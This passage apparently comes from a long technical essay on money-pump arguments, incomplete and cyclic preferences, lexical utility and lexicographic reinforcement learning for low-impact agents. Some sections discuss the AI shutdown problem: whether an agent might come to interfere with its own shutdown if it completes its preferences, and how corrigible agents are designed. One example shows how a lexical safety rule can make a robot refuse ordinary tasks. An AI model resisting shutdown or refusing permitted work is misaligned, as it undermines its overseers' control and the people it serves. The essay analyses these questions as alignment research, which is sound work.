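- It might change its preferences when it adopts the plan. Then it avoids the pump only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit.
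- It might make itself unable to deviate. This adds an option that the original problem didn't contain, and the trader could charge for it.
- It might care about keeping to its plan. Once the third offer arrives, however, the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and Gustafsson thinks that caring about the plan for its own sake is irrational.

He offers these replies to defend what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The SER agent with the coin would have to violate this principle to keep to its plan.

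The replies are more convincing as a criticism of the preferences than as a prediction of losses. People may find it hard to stick to a plan, but a designer can program a robot to follow one. Gustafsson would say that such a robot faces a different decision problem or no longer acts on its original preferences, but in either case it keeps A without paying.

### A weaker pump for incomplete preferences

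A robot that relies on Pareto dominance has no cyclic preferences, but a trader can try to exploit it in another way. Suppose the robot holds A+ = (3,2,2), the improved version of A. The trader offers to swap A+ for B, and then B for A. The robot can't compare the plans in either trade, so it doesn't consider either trade a change for the worse. But if it makes both trades, it ends up with A, which A+ dominates.

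The robot's preferences permit these trades but don't require them. If it tosses a coin whenever it can't compare two plans, it keeps A+ half the time, stops at B a quarter of the time, and makes both trades a quarter of the time. Stopping at B is not clearly a loss for the robot or a gain for the trader.

A cautious robot could refuse the first trade. Accepting it could lead to something worse than A+ and can't lead to anything better. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this precaution, and then builds a pump that exploits it. The robot again starts with A+ and knows that the trader will leave once it accepts an offer:

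| Offer | What the robot gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A+ with slightly more impact: (3, 2, 1.5) |
| 2 | A: (3, 2, 1) |
| 3 | B: (2, 1, 3) |
| 4 | B with slightly more impact: (2, 1, 2.5) |

1. At the fourth offer, the robot can't compare its options, so it might keep A+ or take the worse version of B.
2. At the third, refusing could therefore lead to something worse than B and can't lead to anything better than B. A cautious robot accepts.
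3. At the second, it has a choice between A and B, which it can't compare, so it might take either.
4. At the first, refusing could lead to A, which is worse than the plan on offer, or to B, which is no better. A cautious robot accepts.

The robot ends up with (3, 2, 1.5) when it could have kept A+. It has to go along with this pump at every step that matters, but only because it expects to choose arbitrarily later.

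### Rules that block the weaker pump

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that removes this expectation: never take an option worse than one you have already turned down. A robot that has swapped A+ for B must then refuse A. In the four-offer pump, it would refuse the fourth offer because it has already turned down B, and the second because it has already turned down (3, 2, 1.5). If it refuses the first offer, it can therefore end up only with A+ or B. A+ is better than the first offer, and B is not worse, so the robot has no reason to pay.

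This rule protects what the robot has, but the robot can still miss a gain. Suppose it starts with A, and the trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A+. A robot that refuses the first swap keeps A when it could have had A+. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never passes up a sure gain. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent compares whole plans and then keeps to those it has not ruled out. Keeping A is worse than swapping twice, so the robot rules it out and swaps for B. It may then stop at B or go on to A+.

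The rule builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rationality requires neither Completeness nor Transitivity. Instead, Bradley argues, rationality requires that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, ends in an option strictly better than the first. He shows that his choice rule, Strong Maximality, always permits at least one option if and only if this condition holds. The Pareto robot meets the condition, but the counting robot doesn't.

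In a forum reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objects that the robot holding B has no reason to refuse A, since nothing it can still obtain is better than A and what it held earlier, A+, is irrelevant. This objection again relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which is less persuasive here. A cyclic agent that keeps to its plan has to refuse something it prefers, whereas the Pareto robot uses its plan only to decide between options it can't compare. Even if it has no reason to refuse A, it has no reason to accept A either. Gustafsson's argument also implies that the first swap is irrational for a robot that is certain it would stop at B, although such a robot runs no risk of ending up with A. His conclusion about rationality may still be correct, but a robot that follows Thornley's rule loses nothing in his money pump.

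John Wentworth suggests a simpler rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He compares an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee in which every member has a veto. The committee keeps its current option unless the new one is at least as good for every member. The Pareto robot's three objectives are the members of its committee. It refuses to swap A+ for B because task value and resource saving would fall. No trade lowers any of its scores, so no series of trades can leave it with a plan worse than the one it started with. It doesn't need to remember past choices or foresee future offers to avoid such losses.

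Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over finitely many options. His main example is a financial market, where traders accept only exchanges that don't make them worse off. Nobody can extract free money from the market, but no single utility function describes its behaviour, because prices and holdings depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

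### Does a committee gain by completing its preferences?

The committee's rule can also make it miss an improvement, because it refuses to swap A for B even when A+ would have come next. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), the speaker who defends utility functions concedes that avoiding money pumps doesn't guarantee that an agent has a utility function. The agent must also not pass up free money.

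Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a co-author, argues that committee members can do better by signing a contract. In its example, John and David share a pizza and have several chances to exchange it for another. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they will sometimes exchange mushroom for anchovy and sometimes exchange anchovy for pepperoni.

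The contract might still hurt one of them if the second exchange comes up much more often than the first. The solution is to randomise. The workshop robot can illustrate this. Suppose it starts a quarter of its days with A and the rest with B. On days when it starts with A, the trader offers B, and on days when it starts with B, the trader offers A+. Here are three policies and their average scores:

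| Policy | Task value | Resource saving | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto both trades | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Accept both trades | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Accept B for A always, and A+ for B a third of the time | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 |

Accepting every trade raises two averages and lowers the third. Under the randomised policy, the robot ends up with B as often as before and with A+ instead of A on the remaining days, so it scores higher on low impact and no lower on any other objective.

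*Why Not Subagents?* generalises this to any agent that prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. If an agent's preferences contain no such triple, a utility function already describes them. The agent's options fall into fully ranked groups, with no preferences inside a group, so each group can be given a number. Agents therefore have an incentive to fill in their missing preferences until a single utility function describes them. This function ranks only outcomes that are certain, not lotteries, so the argument doesn't establish Independence or Continuity.

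This argument matters partly because of AI safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can switch off safely, that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. Thornley proposed incomplete preferences as a solution. An agent that can't compare being switched off with continuing, even when one of them becomes slightly better, has no reason to give up anything to get either. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, this lack of preference might not last.

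The argument has several gaps, some of which *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges. It assumes that John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. A designer or a training process could supply the foresight, but then the designer gains by completing the preferences, and a designer who wants the robot to stay easy to switch off can choose not to complete them. John and David must also agree about which exchanges are likely, or they may not find odds that suit them both.

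The gain comes from replacing the veto, which an agent can do without completing its preferences. A robot that follows Petersen's rule and knows that B leads to A+ takes B. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether the day will start with A or B, it also rules out vetoing both trades, because the randomised policy has a better average on low impact and equal averages on the other objectives. The robot needs to know roughly which offers to expect. If it doesn't, it will sometimes miss a gain, but so will an agent with complete preferences.

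A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is the process by which an agent's earlier choices restrict its later ones until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. According to the commenter, Petersen's agent restricts itself this way at the start, when it picks a plan. The fungibility theorem supports the objection for any one set of expected offers, since a policy that no other policy or mixture dominates always maximises some weighted sum of average scores. But the robot can use different weights for the next set of offers. If it only faces single choices, it may pick B over A+ one day and A over B the next. No single utility function that ranks A+ above A would allow both choices. Whether this leaves enough incompleteness to keep an agent from interfering with its own shutdown depends on how far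 into the future each plan extends.

### Can a cycle be rational?

Some philosophers accept that certain people have cyclic preferences and deny that this is a fault. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives the example of Fred, who is choosing lunch. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann assigns numbers to the differences:

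| Change | Gain in taste | Gain in money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Fred prefers each change to staying where he is. He is using an additive-difference rule with a curved function for money, and Tversky's theorem leads us to expect a cycle from such a rule. Baumann argues that Fred is responding sensibly to two criteria, one of which is not linear, and that calling him irrational just because his preferences are intransitive assumes what is in dispute. Baumann does require Transitivity when only one criterion matters, so his defence of Fred does not extend to someone who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana.

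Baumann first replies to the money pump that a rational person would refuse the deal on realising what was happening. The Upfront Money Pump answers this because it works on someone who knows exactly what is happening. Suppose Fred has the pizza, and a trader offers first to leave him alone for a penny, then to exchange the pizza for saltimbocca at the full price difference, and finally to exchange the saltimbocca for spaghetti. Fred would accept the last offer, so he would accept the second, and he therefore pays the penny at the first.

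Baumann also points out that many people accept intransitive indifference, such as indifference to each extra grain of sugar because one grain can't be tasted, although a money pump works against it just as easily. Gustafsson accepts the comparison but argues that intransitive indifference is irrational too. Baumann's last reply is that if Fred's cycle is justified on other grounds, any loss is unavoidable and Fred is not to blame for it. This reply depends on whether the cycle can be justified on those other grounds.

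Baumann's main argument is that utility is comparative. He denies that Fred could rank the lunches by giving each its own value, because a desire for something is always a preference for it over something else. But von Neumann and Morgenstern also derive utilities entirely from comparisons, and they still assign one number to each option. The fact that people evaluate options by comparing them also doesn't explain why $4 should matter hundreds of times as much as $2.

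Baumann later adds a restriction that causes a further problem. He allows cycles only among options that are all good or all bad, because otherwise a bad option could be better than a good one. Suppose all three restaurants add the same cover charge. The differences in taste and price stay the same, so Fred's preferences should still form a cycle. But as the charge rises, one lunch is likely to become worse than going hungry while another is still better. Fred's preferences must then stop forming a cycle, which a theory based only on differences can't easily explain.

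Cycles also conflict with dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it prefers the first gamble's result in every case. Suppose a die decides between three equally likely cases. One gamble gives the counting robot A, B and C in these cases, respectively, and another gives it B, C and A. The robot prefers the first gamble's result in every case, yet both gambles offer the same plans with the same probabilities. Baumann accepts that principles of dominance would need to change but doesn't propose a replacement.

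Nurmi defends cycles that come from majority counting, as in his example of the three universities. He concludes that it is "not at all irrational" to have intransitive preferences when options differ on several criteria. His example shows how a reasonable person could arrive at a cycle, but not why that person should trust the counting rule. Each university comes first on one criterion, second on another and third on the remaining one, and Nurmi treats the criteria as about equally important. Someone who knows only this would naturally judge the three equally good. Majority counting also ignores the size of the differences, even when it is known.

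The philosopher Larry Temkin, whose view Baumann summarises, holds that different factors can matter in different comparisons. His best-known cases are long series of pains that start with three days of severe torture and end with a hangnail that lasts an extremely long time. Each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer, so it seems worse. Most people think the torture is worse than the hangnail, which completes a cycle. Intensity seems to decide the comparison between the torture and the hangnail, while duration decides the comparisons between neighbouring pains.

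John Broome replies that "better than" means having more goodness, just as "taller than" means having more height, so it must be transitive. Temkin's supporters can answer that this assumes goodness is a single quantity. A stronger reply to Temkin is that an argument against Transitivity becomes trivial if the standard of comparison changes between pairs. The robot that rescales each pair of plans has cyclic preferences because rescaling changes the weights, and so changes the standard.

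If the new factor is a real feature of an option, the agent can include it in the option's description. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. Staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home to avoid Rome are different outcomes, and if we list them separately, the three preferences don't form a cycle. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only where it is rational to care about them, because otherwise we could remove any cycle by describing the options in enough detail. This reply works less well against the series of pains, because a hangnail feels the same whatever we compare it with. Anyone who wants to avoid that cycle has to reject one of the comparisons.

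### When the cost arises

Thornley emphasises that the conclusions of money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, so they are not theorems, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. The Upfront Money Pump works only if the agent knows the offers, chooses by its current preferences at each step, and cannot commit in advance to later choices. The four-offer pump also requires the agent to choose arbitrarily between options it can't compare, regardless of what it has already refused.

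Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a rational failure in even one possible situation, however unlikely, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. He doesn't claim that such situations are common. A designer is concerned instead with how much the robot will actually lose.

The same loss can happen without a trader. Suppose the counting robot checks its current plan against one alternative every few minutes, and each switch uses some energy. It could keep switching from A to C, C to B and B back to A all day without tidying anything. A designer can prevent this by making the robot choose once and finish what it starts, or by giving it fixed weights. A Pareto robot that switches only when no score falls never has this problem, but it may keep a plan that two switches would have improved.

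An agent with cyclic or incomplete preferences can therefore end up worse off if it receives certain offers in a certain order and can't plan ahead or keep to its plans. Highly capable agents are likely to be better at both, so they have less reason to change their preferences to avoid a money pump.

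## Lexical priority: ranking the objectives instead of weighing them

A robot with a finite penalty for breaking things will accept a small enough chance of a breakage in return for more task value. A designer who wants to rule out such trades can rank the objectives instead. Under a lexical order, an agent compares two lotteries by their averages on the first objective, and it uses a later objective only if the lotteries tie exactly on all the earlier ones. Dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

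Suppose the workshop robot ranks low impact first, then task value, then resource saving. Its plans, with scores still listed in the order task value, resource saving, low impact, are A = (3,2,1), B = (2,1,3), C = (1,3,2) and A+ = (3,2,2), the version of A with less impact. B comes first because it scores 3 on low impact. A+ and C tie at 2, so task value decides between them and A+ comes second. A comes last because it scores 1 on low impact.

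Three of the four axioms hold:

- Completeness holds because two lotteries either have the same averages throughout or differ somewhere, and the first difference decides.
- Transitivity holds because if p beats q and q beats r, then p is ahead of r at the earliest objective that decided either comparison, and level with r on every objective before it.
- Independence holds because, as under dominance, mixing in a third lottery keeps the sign of every difference, so the same objective still decides.

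Continuity fails. The robot ranks A+ above C and C above A, so continuity requires some mixture of A+ and A to be exactly as good as C. A mixture that gives A with probability ε has an average low-impact score of 2 − ε. For any positive ε, this is below C's score of 2, so the mixture is worse than C. At ε = 0 the mixture is A+, which is better than C.

### Hausner's theorem

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that every preference of this kind has a lexical form. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if one can give each outcome o a list of utilities, u(o) = (u₁(o), …, u_d(o)), such that

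p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(o)u(o) is lexically at least as high as Σ q(o)u(o).

If Continuity also holds, one utility is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The levels of the list don't have to match the designer's objectives. For example, the first level could be a weighted sum of several kinds of harm, and the second a weighted sum of task value and resource saving.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a proof for a finite set of n outcomes. The proof uses the difference p − q for every pair of lotteries in which the agent prefers p to q. Shifting probability in the direction of any of these differences makes a lottery better.

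1. By Transitivity and Independence, adding two such directions gives another one, and no combination of them adds up to zero.
2. All the directions therefore lie on one side of a flat surface through zero, or on the surface itself. This gives a utility function u₁ whose average never falls in a preferred direction and rises in at least one.
3. If the average of u₁ rises in every preferred direction, one level is enough. Otherwise, the same argument applied to the directions that leave it unchanged gives u₂, and so on.
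4. Each repetition removes at least one dimension. The probabilities of n outcomes add up to 1, so they have n − 1 dimensions, and there are at most n − 1 levels.

With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite. Blume et al. note that von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned lexical utility in their book. They also report the view that economists assumed Continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour.

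An agent can give up Completeness as well. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) shows that if the agent's preferences still satisfy Transitivity and a strong form of Independence, a family of lexical rankings can represent them. For example, a robot could use two rankings that both put safety first, with task value second in one and resource saving second in the other. It would prefer the safer of two plans, but it would not rank two equally safe plans if one had more task value and the other saved more resources.

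### Why one number is not enough

No finite weight on the first objective reproduces a lexical order over all lotteries, since a gain on the second can always outweigh a small enough loss on the first. A cleverer formula doesn't help either. Suppose a function f represents the lexical order on all pairs (x, y) of numbers between 0 and 1:

1. For each x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so f(x, 1) is greater than f(x, 0), and there is a fraction between the two values.
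2. Every pair with a higher x ranks above every pair with a lower x, so the gaps for different values of x don't overlap, and each x has a fraction of its own.
3. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so f can't exist.

The argument only works if x can take a continuous range of values. If the robot chooses from a finite list of plans, a single number for each plan can be enough to represent the ranking. Suppose that low-impact scores on the list are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, and task values lie between 0 and 10. A weighted sum that gives low impact more than 1000 times the weight of task value then ranks the plans lexically by these two objectives. But it doesn't rank lotteries over those plans lexically, because the lotteries' average low-impact scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

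Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks objectives by setting large gaps between their weights. The agent is designed to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. It has separate utilities for deference, preserving access to its off switch, truthfulness, low impact and its task. The task reward is bounded, because an unbounded reward could outweigh the other objectives despite any finite gap. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns each utility with a small error and plans almost optimally, the probability of a safety violation stays within a bound. Finite weights preserve all four axioms, so they can only approximate lexical priority.

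Another method works when the first objective has only two levels, such as permitted and forbidden. A designer can compress the second objective into the range between 0 and 1 and add 1 for permitted actions, so every permitted action scores higher than every forbidden one. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses such a compressing function and identifies which transformations guarantee the priority. But if the robot ranks lotteries by their average score, a small enough chance of a forbidden result can again be worth taking.

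### The cost of absolute priority

If a robot's lexical order puts the risk of breakage first, any reduction in that risk, however small, outweighs any gain on the second objective. Suppose one plan tidies the whole workshop with a 1% chance of breaking something, while another leaves it untidy with a 0.999999% chance of breaking something. The robot leaves the workshop untidy. Almost everything a robot does changes some risk slightly, so exact ties may be too rare for the second objective ever to matter.

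*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* nevertheless recommends lexical levels for AI systems, with the developer's built-in moral principles ranked above users' instructions. In one of its examples, a robot may not take the car to fetch a coffee because of a higher requirement not to kill. But every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot whose first priority was to minimize the probability of killing would refuse even a careful drive, unless staying at home were at least as dangerous. The paper concedes that such priorities are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain.

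Lexical priority is more plausible when many options tie exactly on the first objective. Blume and colleagues describe the economist John Chipman's model of an investor who first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. Ruin gets 0 on the first level and every other result gets 1, so the average on that level is the probability of avoiding ruin. If many portfolios have no chance of ruin, the investor chooses the one with the highest expected wealth. Chipman also modelled people who first maximise their chance of reaching a target level of wealth. This could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets, since insurance protects against a loss that would put the target out of reach, and a ticket may offer the only chance of reaching it.

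### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't say how many levels an agent needs or what they measure. Shakerinava and colleagues derive exactly two levels by assuming that one outcome, o†, is infinitely bad. Their Safety First axiom requires that for all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and every ε above 0,

εo† + (1−ε)p ≺ q.

Any chance of disaster is therefore worse than any safe lottery. They keep Continuity among the safe lotteries and the other three axioms throughout.

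Safety First compares safe lotteries only with risky ones, but Independence extends it to pairs of risky lotteries. Suppose one option has a 60% chance of safety and a small reward, and another has a 50% chance of safety and a large reward. Both include a 40% chance of disaster, which we can remove by Independence. The first option then guarantees safety, while the second has a 5/6 chance of it, so by Safety First the agent prefers the first.

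So the agent must also give up any reward to reduce a 50% risk of disaster to 49.9999%. Many people who would insist on eliminating a risk completely might accept some trade-offs when some risk was unavoidable. Those preferences would violate Independence, much as the popular choices in Allais's puzzle do. Safety First is therefore more demanding when combined with Independence than it looks on its own.

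Shakerinava and his co-authors prove that these assumptions are equivalent to a two-level utility in which a safe outcome o gets (0, u′(o)) and the disaster gets (−1, 0). A lottery's average for the first number is minus the probability of disaster. Its average for the second is the expected utility given safety, multiplied by the probability of safety. The agent compares the second averages only when two lotteries are equally safe, so the multiplication doesn't change their order. Giving the disaster (−1, −1000) instead would make no difference, because it would lower the second averages of equally safe lotteries by the same amount.

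### Lexical planning over time

The same paper extends the result to an agent that collects rewards over a sequence of events. It adds a condition called Memorylessness, under which each event either leaves the order of possible futures unchanged or ends the run, so that nothing afterwards matters. If e is the next event, τ is what follows, r(e) is the reward for e, and γ(e) is a positive multiplier for future rewards, then

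u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ)).

A safe final event gives (0, r(e)), and an unsafe one gives (−1, 0).

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. Suppose the robot earns 4 now and then has a 10% chance of disaster, with a further reward of 5 if it stays safe. With γ(e) = 1, the future is worth (−0.1, 4.5) and the whole run is worth (−0.1, 0.9·4 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 8.1). The 4 is multiplied by 0.9 because it doesn't count if the disaster happens.

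Earlier work on lexical agents usually calculated each objective separately, which can change what an agent does. Suppose the robot can earn a reward of 5 either before or after a step with a 10% chance of disaster. If it adds up task rewards without considering safety, the reward is worth 5 before the step and 4.5 after it, so the robot has a reason to collect it first. The recursive equation gives 4.5 in both cases.

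Shakerinava and colleagues show that in a finite Markov decision process whose rewards are vectors compared lexically, some policy is optimal from every starting state. This policy is stationary and deterministic. A limit on expected cost guarantees neither property, which is why the robot in the corridor gave up its plan when it found the workshop open. A lexical robot keeps its plan because the chance of finding the door locked is the same for every job, so by Independence it doesn't affect how the robot ranks the jobs.

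This theorem assumes that the multiplier on each objective's own future value is below 1, so it doesn't directly cover the Safety First case, where the multiplier on safety is 1. A fixed limit on the number of steps solves the problem, because the agent can work back from the last step.

The paper's general theorem for sequences is also too strong, because a finite number of levels is not always enough. Suppose there is only one kind of event. To compare two lotteries, the agent finds the longest sequence to which they give different probabilities, and prefers the lottery that makes that sequence more likely. These preferences satisfy Memorylessness and every axiom except Continuity. But the agent is never indifferent between two different lotteries, whereas any finite list of averages is identical for some pairs of different lotteries. The Safety First result avoids this problem because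 it assumes Continuity among safe lotteries.

Lexical priority and a strict limit differ when some risk is unavoidable. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an agent whose target lies beyond an unsafe region. With a finite penalty, the agent may cross the region, while with either lexical priority or a limit of zero risk, it goes around. If every path crosses the region, no path meets the zero limit, but the lexical agent still chooses the path with the lowest risk.

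### Slack

One way to give the second objective more influence is to allow some slack on the first. The agent finds the best available value on the first objective, keeps every plan within a set margin of that value, and picks the one that does best on the second. Under the pairwise tolerance rule, the agent instead compares two plans at a time and measures the margin between them.

The three plans that formed a cycle under the tolerance rule were P = (3,10), Q = (4,8) and R = (5,6). The numbers are impact and cost, and lower is better for both. With a slack of 1 on impact, the robot makes these choices:

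| Menu | Lowest impact | Plans within the slack | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 3 | P, Q | Q |
| P, Q | 3 | P, Q | Q |
| Q, R | 4 | Q, R | R |
| P, R | 3 | P | P |

The robot can always make a choice from the full menu, although its choices from pairs still form a cycle. Its choices are also menu-dependent: it chooses Q when all three plans are available but R when only Q and R are, so removing P, which it wasn't going to choose, changes its choice.

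The robot can drift toward plans with more impact if it decides again whenever its options change. Suppose it picks Q, and then P becomes impossible. It switches to R, which has 2 more units of impact than the best original plan, although the slack was only 1. With more plans, such as (6,4) and (7,2), it could drift further each time the plan with the lowest impact disappeared. A designer can prevent this by always measuring the slack from the best value at the start.

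Unlike a fixed limit, slack doesn't require the designer to know in advance how much safety is possible. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about its own algorithms. It also shows that losses can add up when an agent applies slack at every step. A tolerance of τ per step can lead to a total loss on the first objective of up to τ/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10.

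### Absolute thresholds

The designer can instead set a threshold T at which safety is good enough. The agent then replaces the average safety score x with min(T, x) and compares the results lexically. The safer option wins unless both options reach T, in which case extra safety has no value and the second objective decides.

Completeness and Transitivity hold because the agent compares every lottery by the same two numbers, regardless of the menu. Independence fails. Suppose each pair gives safety and task value, with higher numbers better, and T is 10:

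| Comparison | First option | Second option | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each option alone | (10,5) | (12,0) | First |
| Each mixed evenly with (0,0) | (5,2.5) | (6,0) | Second |

Both original options reach the safety threshold, so they are ranked by task value, but after mixing neither reaches it, so they are ranked by safety. A limit on average cost has the same problem if the designer ranks lotteries above the limit by how far they exceed it, because this is the same rule except that lower values are better.

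Applying the threshold to each outcome before averaging restores Independence. The two mixtures then have a capped safety average of 5 each, and task value favours the first, as before. By Hausner's theorem, this is an ordinary lexical order over expected utilities. But the original objection returns, because an option with safety 10 for certain now beats one with a one-in-a-million chance of safety 9.9 and safety 10 otherwise, whatever their task values. The robot can tolerate such small risks if the threshold is applied to the average instead, but its preferences then violate Independence.

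An agent that plans over time must also know what the threshold applies to. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies it to the reward the agent expects from its current state onwards. Suppose the designer considers a total impact of 10 units acceptable. Under this rule, a robot that has already caused 8 units could cause another 10, for a total of 18, unless its state description includes what it has already done.

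### Learning a lexical policy

Gábor and two co-authors introduced thresholded lexical priority to reinforcement learning in 1998. In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib developed a planning algorithm that allows slack on each objective and proved that it converges. They also let the order of priority depend on the state, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes.

The algorithms of Skalse and colleagues work with trial-and-error learning methods. One version estimates the total reward each action will bring for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best on the first objective, then narrows those in the same way on the second, and so on. The proof that it finds a lexically optimal policy requires τ to be smaller than every difference between two actions' true values, and designers generally can't know those differences beforehand.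 This condition presumably applies only to actions whose values differ, since otherwise it would exclude exact ties, the only cases in which a lower objective matters.

Another version adjusts the agent's policy directly. It improves the first objective, then more slowly improves the second while limiting any loss on the first. At each step it uses a weighted sum of the objectives, but it keeps changing the weights to protect the higher priorities.

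These guarantees cover the policy that the agent eventually learns, but the agent may behave unsafely while it is learning. Masking, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, can also enforce the priority during learning, but it relies on the designer or a separate system to identify those actions correctly.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier methods as heuristics that lack guarantees and sometimes fail to reach the goal. They explain that the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, doesn't apply to these methods. This is compatible with Shakerinava and colleagues' recursive equation. With a threshold on average safety, the best action in one state can depend on how safe the other possible branches are. Pure lexical priority avoids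 this dependence because it satisfies Independence.

Tercan and Prabhu propose a projection algorithm instead. *LPPG-RL* (2025) develops a related approach for continuous environments. It searches for policy changes that respect all the higher-priority objectives. The paper claims that this method guarantees strict priority without a search for extreme weights.

### Experiments with low-impact agents

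In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested several lexical rules on agents with one reward for their task and another for leaving their environment alone. The impact reward at each step is the change in a measure of how undisturbed the environment is, so an agent that drops a bottle loses a point and regains it by picking the bottle up. They also gave each environment a hidden performance score, which includes penalties for damage that the task reward omits.

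There were four small grid worlds:

- In *Breakable Bottles*, the agent delivers two bottles along a corridor. Carrying both at once is faster, but it may drop one on any square between the ends, with a probability of 10%. The task reward is 25 per bottle minus 1 per step, and the hidden score subtracts 50 for each bottle left on the floor.
- *Unbreakable Bottles* is the same, except that the agent can pick up a bottle it has dropped.
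- In *Sokoban*, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, which is irreversible, or take more steps and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. The hidden score subtracts 25 for each wall that the box finally touches.
- In *Doors*, the agent can walk around a corridor in 10 moves, go through the doors in 6, or close them behind it and take 8. The hidden score subtracts 10 for leaving a door open.

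In 2023, other researchers trained agents in these worlds for 5,000 runs and then tested them for 100, repeating each experiment 100 times. The threshold agent first had to reach a set level of the impact reward and then maximised its task reward. A smooth alternative took a curved function of each objective's expected value, which penalised losses much more heavily than it rewarded gains, and added the results. The table gives the average hidden scores after training, along with those of two agents that used weighted sums:

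| World | Equal weights | Impact weighted 100 times | Threshold | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.70 | 43.62 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |

The threshold agent did far better than the agent with equal weights in three of the four worlds. But a weighted sum with a large enough weight on impact did practically as well in all four, and it satisfies every axiom. These worlds have few states and actions, so they are the kind of setting where a finite weight can replace lexical priority. The experiments don't show that a lexical rule can learn anything that a weighted sum can't.

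They do show a difference in what the designer has to specify. When the researchers multiplied the task reward by factors from 0.01 to 100, the threshold agent's final scores barely changed. In Breakable Bottles, the equal-weight agent's score fell from 36.00 at the smallest factor to 16.25 at the largest. The threshold agent's designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between impact and task value, but does have to set a threshold in the right units. When the researchers cut the impact reward to a hundredth of its size without adjusting the threshold, the agent's scores fell to 17.32 in Breakable Bottles, −4 in Sokoban and 25 in Doors.

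The threshold also slowed learning in Breakable Bottles, where the agent averaged 1.81 during training, compared with 6.54 for the smooth rule. In some repetitions its progress on the task stalled at around 2,000 runs and recovered only by about 4,000. An agent that still takes random exploratory actions probably faces too much risk of a breakage whenever it tries to finish, so it stops trying. The risk fell as exploration decreased. In Sokoban the threshold agent did better, with 10.76 compared with −10.29 for the smooth rule.

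Coarser feedback seems to be part of the problem. When the researchers rounded the values that the smooth rule used, its performance generally declined, most clearly in Breakable Bottles. However, the smooth rule violates Independence because it applies a curved function to expected values. Other rules that average before combining objectives can violate it too.

Vamplew and colleagues had also found that errors in an agent's estimates cause problems when it chooses actions non-linearly. Suppose two actions both have a true safety value of 10, exactly at the threshold, but the agent estimates them as 9.99 and 10.01. It picks the second even if the first has a much higher task value. In a weighted sum, the 0.02 difference would matter only in proportion to the weight on safety. Slack can absorb errors this small among the safest actions, but they can still decide whether an action at the edge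 of the margin is included.

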